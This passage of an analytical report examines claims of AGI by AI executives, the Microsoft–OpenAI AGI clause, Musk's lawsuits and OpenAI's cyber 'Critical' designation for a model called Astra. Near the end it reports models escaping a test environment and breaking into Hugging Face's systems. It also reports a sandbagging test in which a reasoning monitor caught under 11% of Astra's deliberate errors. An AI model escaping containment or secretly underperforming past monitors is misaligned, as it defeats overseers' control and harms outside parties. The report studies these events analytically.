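| Altman, September 2023 | nobody (a joke) | OpenAI has AGI | none | Reddit comment | none | joke |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI | it knows how to build AGI | alludes to a traditional one | personal blog | none | close to an official position, but about know-how |
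| Altman, early 2026 | unclear ("we") | AGI is basically built, or very close | none | magazine interview | none | personal view, later withdrawn |
| Huang, March 2026 | himself | AGI exists | Fridman's $1 billion company | podcast | none | personal view |
| Altman, July 2026 | himself | AGI is very close | partial: two missing abilities | podcast | none | personal view (a forecast) |
| Brockman, September 2026 | himself | "we're there"; the AGI era has begun | none | press briefing | none | personal view and AGI-era statement |
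| Huang, September 2026 | himself, perhaps Nvidia | AGI arrived with Astra | none | post on X | none | personal view of another company's model |
| Imaginary: "Our model meets the Charter's definition" | the company | it has achieved AGI | the Charter's | signed company post | none | formal declaration |
| Imaginary: a notice to a partner under an AGI clause | the company | it has achieved AGI | the contract's | legal notice | changes the partner's rights | binding declaration |

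The early 2026 remark is the hardest to classify. Altman was discussing OpenAI's work in an interview about the company, so a listener could reasonably have taken the remark as OpenAI's position. It counts as a personal view mainly because he could take it back within days without OpenAI having to correct anything.

### Replies to Brockman and Huang

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells the chips, though that doesn't show he was wrong. Marcus's better objection, reported in Chinese by 许 in *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！*, was that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate will. In Searle's terms, Huang had made an assertion and expected people to treat it as a declaration. Marcus then judged that Astra met one or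 two of his own ten criteria.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, rejected Brockman's claim. He told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Others can check that prediction, and it is a strong reply to anyone who says Astra matches people at everything. Brockman had not gone that far, however, and a system could fail at some tasks a child can do and still do most paid work better than people.

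Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, didn't think Astra had achieved AGI either, but in her case because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it against. She asked of the phrase "generally smarter than humans," "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Her argument counts as much against Walsh's denial that AGI has arrived as against Brockman's claim that it has. Walsh avoids this problem by naming a standard, all human cognitive abilities, and Brockman could do the same.

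After testing Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles Brockman had cited, stated its official position briefly and clearly: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI could have included a similar sentence, or its opposite, in the launch post.

Some executives would rather drop the term "AGI". Field observed in March 2026 that technology leaders had been distancing themselves from it and inventing new terms for much the same thing. Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term", a remark that circulated through a blog post and that Information Age attributes to a podcast called *Sources*. Rejecting the term is a comment on language and leaves open what the machines can do.

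### The other companies and their leaders

None of OpenAI's main rivals appears to have formally declared AGI. The gap between what their leaders say and what the companies publish is wider at some than at others.

At Google DeepMind, the researchers' position is close to the company's. AGI has been the company's stated aim from the start, and Kahn notes that Shane Legg put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan in 2010. Legg is also among the researchers behind the company's 2026 framework for measuring AGI. By Kahn's account, they suggest that a system should at least match the median person in all of the framework's ten cognitive faculties, and they find today's models "jagged", far above most people in some faculties and well below them in others. A research paper isn't quite company policy, but the company's leader, Demis Hassabis, also speaks of AGI as still to come.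 In July 2026 he was calling for urgent action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

In October, seven weeks after Astra's launch, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI could come by 2028 or 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) describes this as a shorter timeline than he had given before. The forecast implies that AGI has not yet arrived, which puts him at odds with Brockman. As a competitor, Hassabis has reason not to concede that OpenAI got there first, but he holds his own company's models to the same demanding standard. Bauschard describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 would have to come up with general relativity. Most physicists of 1910 would have failed that test, so it seems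 to fit a more ambitious idea of AGI than Hassabis's usual definition, which is based on the cognitive tasks that humans can do.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly avoid the term "AGI". In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that he disliked the term as imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He used "powerful AI" instead, meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields. Anthropic used the same phrase in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which said the company expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. This official position includes a date and a description, so it is easier to hold the company to than most remarks about AGI. But because the term is different, Anthropic could announce that powerful AI had arrived without making any claim about AGI.

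Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. By the summer of 2025, he had named the company's new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and written in a letter on its website that superintelligence was in sight. Because he controls Meta and published the letter on its site, his view can reasonably be treated as the company's. But "in sight" is a forecast, and superintelligence is usually considered harder to reach than AGI.

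Microsoft and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, seem further apart. In March 2023 a team of Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Kahn goes a little too far in treating the paper as Microsoft's own marketing, because researchers at large companies publish many things that their employers don't adopt as policy, and the claim itself includes the word "incomplete". Altman distanced himself from the enthusiasm at the time by calling GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited".

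Nadella has consistently dismissed claims of AGI. Communications of the ACM's *Microsoft CEO Admits AI Is Generating Basically No Value* quotes him on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he said of companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves, his own included, "that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me". He wanted to see economic growth instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* adds that he cited growth of about 2% in developed countries as a sign that AI hadn't yet transformed the economy. Growth is harder to game than a benchmark, but it would be slow to reflect AGI because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

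According to Blockchain.News' *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* (2026), Nadella replied, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," when Forbes asked him in early 2026 about Altman's claim to "basically have built AGI." Deep News' *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire* reports that he also said it wasn't for him or Altman to declare AGI. He was right that neither man could bring AGI about by announcing it, but Altman could still assert on OpenAI's behalf that it existed and take responsibility if he turned out to be wrong. Nadella wasn't neutral either, since some of Microsoft's rights under its agreements with OpenAI had for years depended on AGI not having arrived.

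Elon Musk has made the most varied statements. The official mission of his company xAI, to understand the universe, includes no commitment about AGI, but Musk himself likes to give dates and odds. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and in October 2025 he put the chance that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising.

In February 2024 Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, sued the company in San Francisco and asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. Musk's claim was an assertion about a rival's model that few AI researchers would have agreed with, but the same statement from a judge could have changed what Microsoft was allowed to use. Musk dropped the suit that June, before any court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

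## Contracts and commitments in which the word AGI had consequences

The licence at issue in Musk's 2024 lawsuit gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. Its terms on AGI, which became known as the AGI clause, lasted from 2019 until April 2026. During that time, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who could declare AGI, what test would apply, and how much Microsoft would lose if that happened.

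### The 2019 licence

OpenAI needed a lot of money but did not want to become a product company to get it. In the July 2019 post that Willison quotes, it said that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. It could then earn money from the technology it developed on the way to AGI while keeping AGI itself for its mission.

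The companies kept the contract private for nearly seven years, until it appeared among the exhibits in Musk's second lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract is 36 pages long and defines AGI almost exactly as the Charter does, but as a single "system" rather than "systems". This arguably makes the contract a little more demanding, because ten specialised programs that together outperformed people at most paid work might meet the Charter's definition, but no single one of them would meet the contract's. The contract's definition is otherwise just as ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more in a document that determines who owns what.

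Musk (2024, *Complaint*) says that it was up to OpenAI's nonprofit board, "not Microsoft", to resolve the ambiguity, and Kahn recounts reports that match this. The board could therefore make a binding declaration of AGI on its own.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Musk described the licence as covering only pre-AGI technology, which implies that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models such as GPT-3, which it had licensed exclusively in September 2020. According to Willison, a declaration of AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. On either account, an early declaration favoured OpenAI, because it would have kept OpenAI's most valuable system from Microsoft, its largest investor, which had no vote on the matter.

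In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine jokingly imagined OpenAI's board declaring AGI, writing its investors a cheque for the limited return they had agreed to, saying "bye", and going back to benefiting humanity. The contract seemed to allow this, but a real board would have hesitated, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power and would probably have needed more of both to run the AGI.

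### The $100 billion test

Microsoft and OpenAI made a further agreement in 2023, which they did not disclose. In December 2024, The Information reported that the agreement included a financial test for AGI, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn at the time.

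Many summaries made the AGI test in the Microsoft-OpenAI deal sound stricter than it was. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* describes AGI under the deal as systems "generating" that sum, but the reported wording required only the ability to generate it. This difference could have changed when OpenAI met the test by years. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion first, AGI under the deal was a long way off, however good the models became. If the ability was enough, OpenAI could have presented a forecast, and the argument would have been about whether the forecast was plausible rather than what counts as intelligence.

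The profit figure may also have been added to the Charter's definition rather than replacing it. The Decoder describes it that way, and the words "only when" make profit necessary without making it sufficient. If both conditions applied, a mediocre chatbot that made large profits from advertising would not have counted as AGI. Nor would a system that outperformed people at most work but earned little because rivals sold something equally good for less. The second case is more troubling for anyone who wanted the contract to track the technology, because competition can remove profits without making a system less capable.

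Evidence from Musk's trial suggests that the AGI target might have risen over time. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. From 2025, that target was to grow by 20% a year, plus inflation, until OpenAI met it. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, said the increases would more than double the figure in less than four years. Four increases of 20% would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. The $92 billion and $100 billion figures come from different documents and may not be connected. But if the AGI test was tied to what investors were owed, its threshold would have risen each year until OpenAI met it.

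It is less clear who would have applied the test. Slashdot describes it as the point at which OpenAI could end certain agreements with Microsoft, which suggests that OpenAI would still have been the one to declare AGI. An early declaration would still have favoured OpenAI, but Microsoft could now have used the figure to dispute it. Microsoft may have had a second protection. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the source was right, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration in the 2020s than the 2019 terms implied.

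### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

The two companies signed another agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration before it became binding for most purposes.

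OpenAI did not publish a definition of AGI with these terms, name the panel's members, or explain who would choose them and how long they would have. The choice of members might have mattered as much as the definition, because a panel of labour economists and one of psychologists could reach opposite verdicts on the same test results.

The panel could refuse a declaration, but nothing in the published terms let it or Microsoft start the process. The Decoder complained that billions of dollars depended on shifting definitions. As an example, it cited Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when they got there. The panel was a decent safeguard against OpenAI declaring AGI on a convenient definition, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from withholding a declaration when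 that was convenient.

Under the October terms, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property "until" AGI. Until then, its cloud service, Azure, would also remain the only one to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. Microsoft would keep "research" rights, which cover the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

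Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed the central term of the 2019 agreement, which had given Microsoft no rights to AGI.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said the terms of their partnership had not changed. In the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether the company had achieved it were the same as before. The companies again chose not to publish the definition.

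Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the terms. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

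The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the main evidence that the clause is gone is those five words about technology progress. Willison read them that way, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger makes this reading fairly safe.

Two of Foley's colleagues at the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft interpreted the trade differently. David Berry thought Microsoft could now pick the best models from several makers, while OpenAI had to be the best to attract cloud providers. Wes Miller saw it as an admission by both companies that neither was clearly in the lead any more. OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon and Google, as Foley points out, so by giving up exclusivity Microsoft was partly approving what was already happening.

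### If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2026

If OpenAI had published a signed statement on 15 January 2026 that one of its models was AGI under the contract, the declaration would have gone to the panel, because the October terms were in force.

Little would have changed while the panel deliberated, except that Microsoft might have been freed from limits on its own AGI work. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was "declared", it had to keep its models within certain limits on computing power. In the published summary, these limits depend on OpenAI's declaration, while the terms on research and revenue depend on the panel's verification. Read literally, the summary means that OpenAI's announcement alone would have released a competitor from the limits, even if the panel later rejected the claim. The full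 contract may be worded more carefully, and since the limits were far above the size of the leading systems of the day, lifting them might not have mattered for a while.

The table follows Microsoft's main rights through each outcome, and then through the same declaration in September, after the April amendment.

| Microsoft's rights | Declared in January, panel agrees | Declared in January, panel disagrees | Declared in September |
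|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | ends | continues | had already ended in April |
| Research rights | end at once | continue through 2030 at the latest | unclear: the April announcement leaves them out |
| Models and products | continue through 2032, including models after AGI | continue through 2032 | continue through 2032 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | ends, apart from any payments still outstanding | continues | continues through 2030, up to the cap |

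The October announcement has exclusivity lasting "until" AGI but doesn't specify whether OpenAI's declaration or the panel's verdict would end it. The table's line on exclusivity is based on the assumption that the verdict would, since it would make little sense to set up a panel and then let the most visible right lapse without its verdict. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the declaration was enough.

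If the panel had agreed, OpenAI's largest immediate gain would probably have been no longer having to share revenue with Microsoft. Slashdot put the share at 20% in late 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would have kept an extra $2 billion of every $10 billion it took in. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so on paper about $540 million of each $2 billion would still have belonged to it, leaving it about $1.46 billion worse off. This is only a rough guide, because most people value a share in a loss-making company less than cash.

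Microsoft would also have lost the research rights almost five years early. It would have kept the models themselves, because the October terms do not count their design, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code that runs them as research. But it would have lost access to the methods behind them and to models that OpenAI built only for internal use. That could have mattered more than the lost money, because Microsoft had just gained the freedom to build AGI by itself.

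Under the published terms, neither OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services nor Microsoft's stake, worth about $135 billion, depended on AGI. A verified declaration would have helped OpenAI financially, but it would have fallen far short of the break with Microsoft that Levine imagined.

If the panel had rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have had to keep paying Microsoft, possibly for a very long time, because the October announcement listed only verification of AGI as ending the revenue share. OpenAI could presumably have tried again with its next model, since the published terms set no limit on attempts. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration under the October version, if the panel agreed, while Microsoft gained from a late one. The stakes were lower than in 2019 because Microsoft would have kept the models either way.

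If OpenAI had waited until 3 September and published the same statement alongside Astra, it would not have affected exclusivity, the licence or the payments under the published terms. OpenAI can stop paying before 2030 only by reaching the cap on total payments. A verified declaration could still have ended the research rights early if the October rule about them survived the amendment and a panel still existed to apply it, but Brockman's remark suggests that the rule did not survive.

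### Musk's request to the court

In his 2024 complaint, Musk asked a court for a binding declaration that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Q*, a system he believed OpenAI was developing, was too. He made both allegations "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes is true but doesn't know first-hand.

Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI included its exam results: the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted the Microsoft researchers' *Sparks* paper. This evidence was at least relevant to a loose idea of AGI, such as the complaint's own "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". It was weak under the definition in the licence, which nobody outside the two companies could then read. Clients pay lawyers to handle cases, and people who pass the bar exam have only started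 learning how to do that. It is also hard to describe a model as "highly autonomous" when it waits for a person to type each request.

Another difficulty was that, by Musk's own account, the contract let OpenAI's board decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. He argued that the board was no longer fit to make that decision. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of its members then left. Musk alleged that Altman had hand-picked their successors with Microsoft's blessing, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to make the judgment. He also objected to Microsoft having a seat on the board.

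Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI, so it had an obvious interest in a board that would not make one, and the 2019 terms provided no way to challenge a board that stayed silent. Musk could have made this argument, the more interesting part of his case, without claiming that GPT-4 was AGI, and his case might have been stronger without that claim.

Musk dropped his first suit and filed another, with a wider request, in federal court in August 2024. *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces part of the complaint, in which he asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void or, failing that, to decide whether GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's next generation of models were AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had by then built products on these models. If the court had found GPT-4o, the newest model he named, to be AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to it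 (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's main argument had become that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. Drew (2026), in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, observed that AGI came up throughout the trial but was not discussed directly. The word was unavoidable because it was in the mission that Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. She wanted the jurors to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

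The jury did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, and the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Because the jury's finding was about deadlines, it is not evidence either way on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and people who cite the verdict as a ruling that OpenAI hasn't built AGI are mistaken.

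By then a ruling on GPT-4 would have mattered less, because on 27 April, three weeks before the verdict, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced the amendment that removed the AGI clause. The trial did make the 2019 contract public, which let outsiders check the wording that the first suit had depended on.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Brockman's remark about triggers may not hold for every investor. In February 2026, while Amazon was still negotiating with OpenAI, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and that another $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, 2026, *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*). Its sources were three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives.

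The final deal has the same structure. Amazon announced an investment of $15 billion, with another $35 billion to follow. According to GeekWire's review of Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if either of two events occurs. One is a stock-market listing, as The Information had reported. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to pay. The public version of the filing redacts the definition of that event.

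The hidden event could be AGI, as The Verge and others speculated. The earlier report was right about the listing, which is some reason to believe it was right about AGI too. But it described terms still under negotiation, and lawyers on both sides had good reason to replace a word as vague as AGI before signing. A revenue target or a finished data centre would be much easier to verify within five days.

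GeekWire thought Altman had signalled that the Amazon deal had no AGI trigger when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Read strictly, his statement rules out terms that stop at AGI, like those in Microsoft's old agreement, but not a payment that starts at AGI, as Amazon's would. Altman could have meant to rule out both, and he probably wasn't choosing his words with this distinction in mind in a television interview.

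If the hidden event is AGI, an early declaration would help OpenAI in a different way than under the Microsoft clause. OpenAI would get up to $35 billion within about a week, less whatever Amazon had already chosen to invest. Amazon would receive shares for its money, whereas Microsoft would have lost a right. Amazon might even welcome the declaration if it could buy the shares at the price agreed in February and AGI had made them worth more. But it would risk paying on a declaration that proved unfounded, and would want a definition or a panel to protect it. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the companies end the collaboration agreement they signed the same day as the investment deal.

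Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing was therefore right about Microsoft's exclusivity and revenue, the widely known terms. Only people who have seen the full Amazon agreement can tell whether it was right about OpenAI's contracts in general.

### The Charter's promise to assist

OpenAI made another commitment that depends on AGI in its 2018 Charter, though not to any particular party. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical condition for acting would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

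The OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival would take effect earlier than any version of the Microsoft clause, because the rival only has to be close to AGI. A forecast can therefore trigger it. This suits its purpose, since OpenAI can't help a rival finish safely once the rival has finished. But it leaves the decision with OpenAI, which would have to judge a competitor's chances, often without seeing its best models, and whether the competitor was careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI could lose its business as a result of either judgement, and the Charter provides no panel to check them. The promise also has no counterparty, so it is hard to see who could enforce it.

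Rivals' public forecasts come close to the suggested condition without clearly meeting it. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, and the earlier date was within about two years. But "could" is weaker than "better than even", and he didn't predict that Google DeepMind would build it first. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 was firmer and fell within two years, but Anthropic didn't specify who would build it first either, and "powerful AI" is its own term. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from either forecast that the promise didn't apply yet, and it could probably conclude the same from almost any forecast a competitor is likely to make.

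Although the Microsoft clause has gone, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would still affect its promise to assist a project that nears AGI before it does. If OpenAI declared that it had already built AGI under the Charter's definition, no rival could get close first, so the promise would no longer apply. Brockman's "we're there" has the same implication if he meant AGI in the Charter's sense, although he was speaking only for himself.

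## What companies do declare formally: capability thresholds

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI formally declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had designated at that level. Two days later, Brockman gave his personal view that "we're there". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company defines in advance and ties to safeguards. Each threshold covers something much narrower than AGI. Statements about thresholds have become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again includes assessments of Critical biological and cybersecurity abilities.

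### How OpenAI defines "Critical"

OpenAI sets the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a safety policy it first published in December 2023. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could create a kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

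A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. ("Hardened" systems have extra protection.) It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

This definition has some of the same problems as the Charter's definition of AGI, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes one "hardened". But an attack on a browser either works or doesn't, so experts can agree on what the model did even if they disagree about the threshold.

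### The tests behind the designation

OpenAI strengthened its claim in less than four weeks. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. On 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and by 1 September it believed that Astra met it.

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench, is probably its least informative, because OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of the test material. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into an attack. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, from 2023, and got in using a 2024 flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently.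 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

The tests on real software are better evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, a goal, and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

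Tests by an outside security firm, Irregular, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The published evidence leaves it debatable whether Astra meets the definition as written. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-protected targets can still resist attack. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and under its framework it can weigh everything it knows instead of applying a fixed pass mark. It also treats test results as a lower bound, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The designation looks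 like a sensible precaution, given evidence that falls slightly short of the literal wording. It may also have helped advertise how capable the model is, though it came with weeks of delay.

### Who decides

OpenAI's staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designates. Under OpenAI's rules, that person makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. For Astra, the group made a recommendation and the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Everyone with a vote works for OpenAI or sits on its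 board, but the process makes clear who is responsible.

OpenAI acknowledges that its reports parallel those in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, under an earlier version of that policy, Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI was in much the same position with Astra on 7 August, but it then claimed that Astra had crossed the relevant threshold.

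### What the designation changed

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued the rest.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because of a separate incident. Fried recounts that in July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

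Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. It described its new safeguards in public posts and in a longer internal report. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. So Astra seems to have reached the threshold before OpenAI had finished the update. OpenAI also chose when to make the designation, so it could put the safeguards in place first. That order is arguably right for safety, but OpenAI's control over the timing means that the halt rule constrained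 it less than the rule's wording suggests.

The new safeguards were still substantial. OpenAI encrypted its internal copies of Astra and began monitoring all of the model's tool use, with alerts to staff who could stop it. It estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Customers noticed the designation mainly through limits on access. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests to write a demonstration attack with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified security workers. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

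### The designation and the AGI remark

| | "Critical" designation | Brockman's AGI remark |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | two alternative conditions, published in 2025 | none named |
| Evidence | benchmarks, attacks on real software, an outside firm's tests | mainly an argument from computer use |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Brockman, for himself |
| Document | company post and system card | none (a press briefing) |
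| Consequence | stronger safeguards, delays and limits on access | none known under a contract or policy |

The designation is an official company position. It works much like a binding declaration because it changes OpenAI's duties under its own commitment, and those duties apply even if the judgement behind the designation is wrong.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement come closer to AGI. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Critical requires fully automated AI research. On the day Brockman said "we're there", OpenAI reported that Astra had not reached even High. One test used 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's mark for High.

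A system could miss this threshold and still be AGI under the Charter's definition, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. But the result is hard to reconcile with Altman's "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", because OpenAI had just reported that Astra fell short of a good mid-career assistant in research engineering.

A model can fail a test on purpose, so OpenAI can be less sure that a model falls below a threshold than that it has passed one. The company told Astra to underperform secretly on a test of dangerous knowledge and used a monitor to read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the test shows Astra's ability to underperform secretly, not its tendency to do so. Still, the company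 concluded that it probably would not catch such underperformance reliably.

### The company can move its own thresholds

OpenAI writes the thresholds, applies them and can change them. In the April 2025 revision it dropped persuasion as a category, saying the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also loosened its limits on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that experts were split over the changes. Under the new version, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to admit this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

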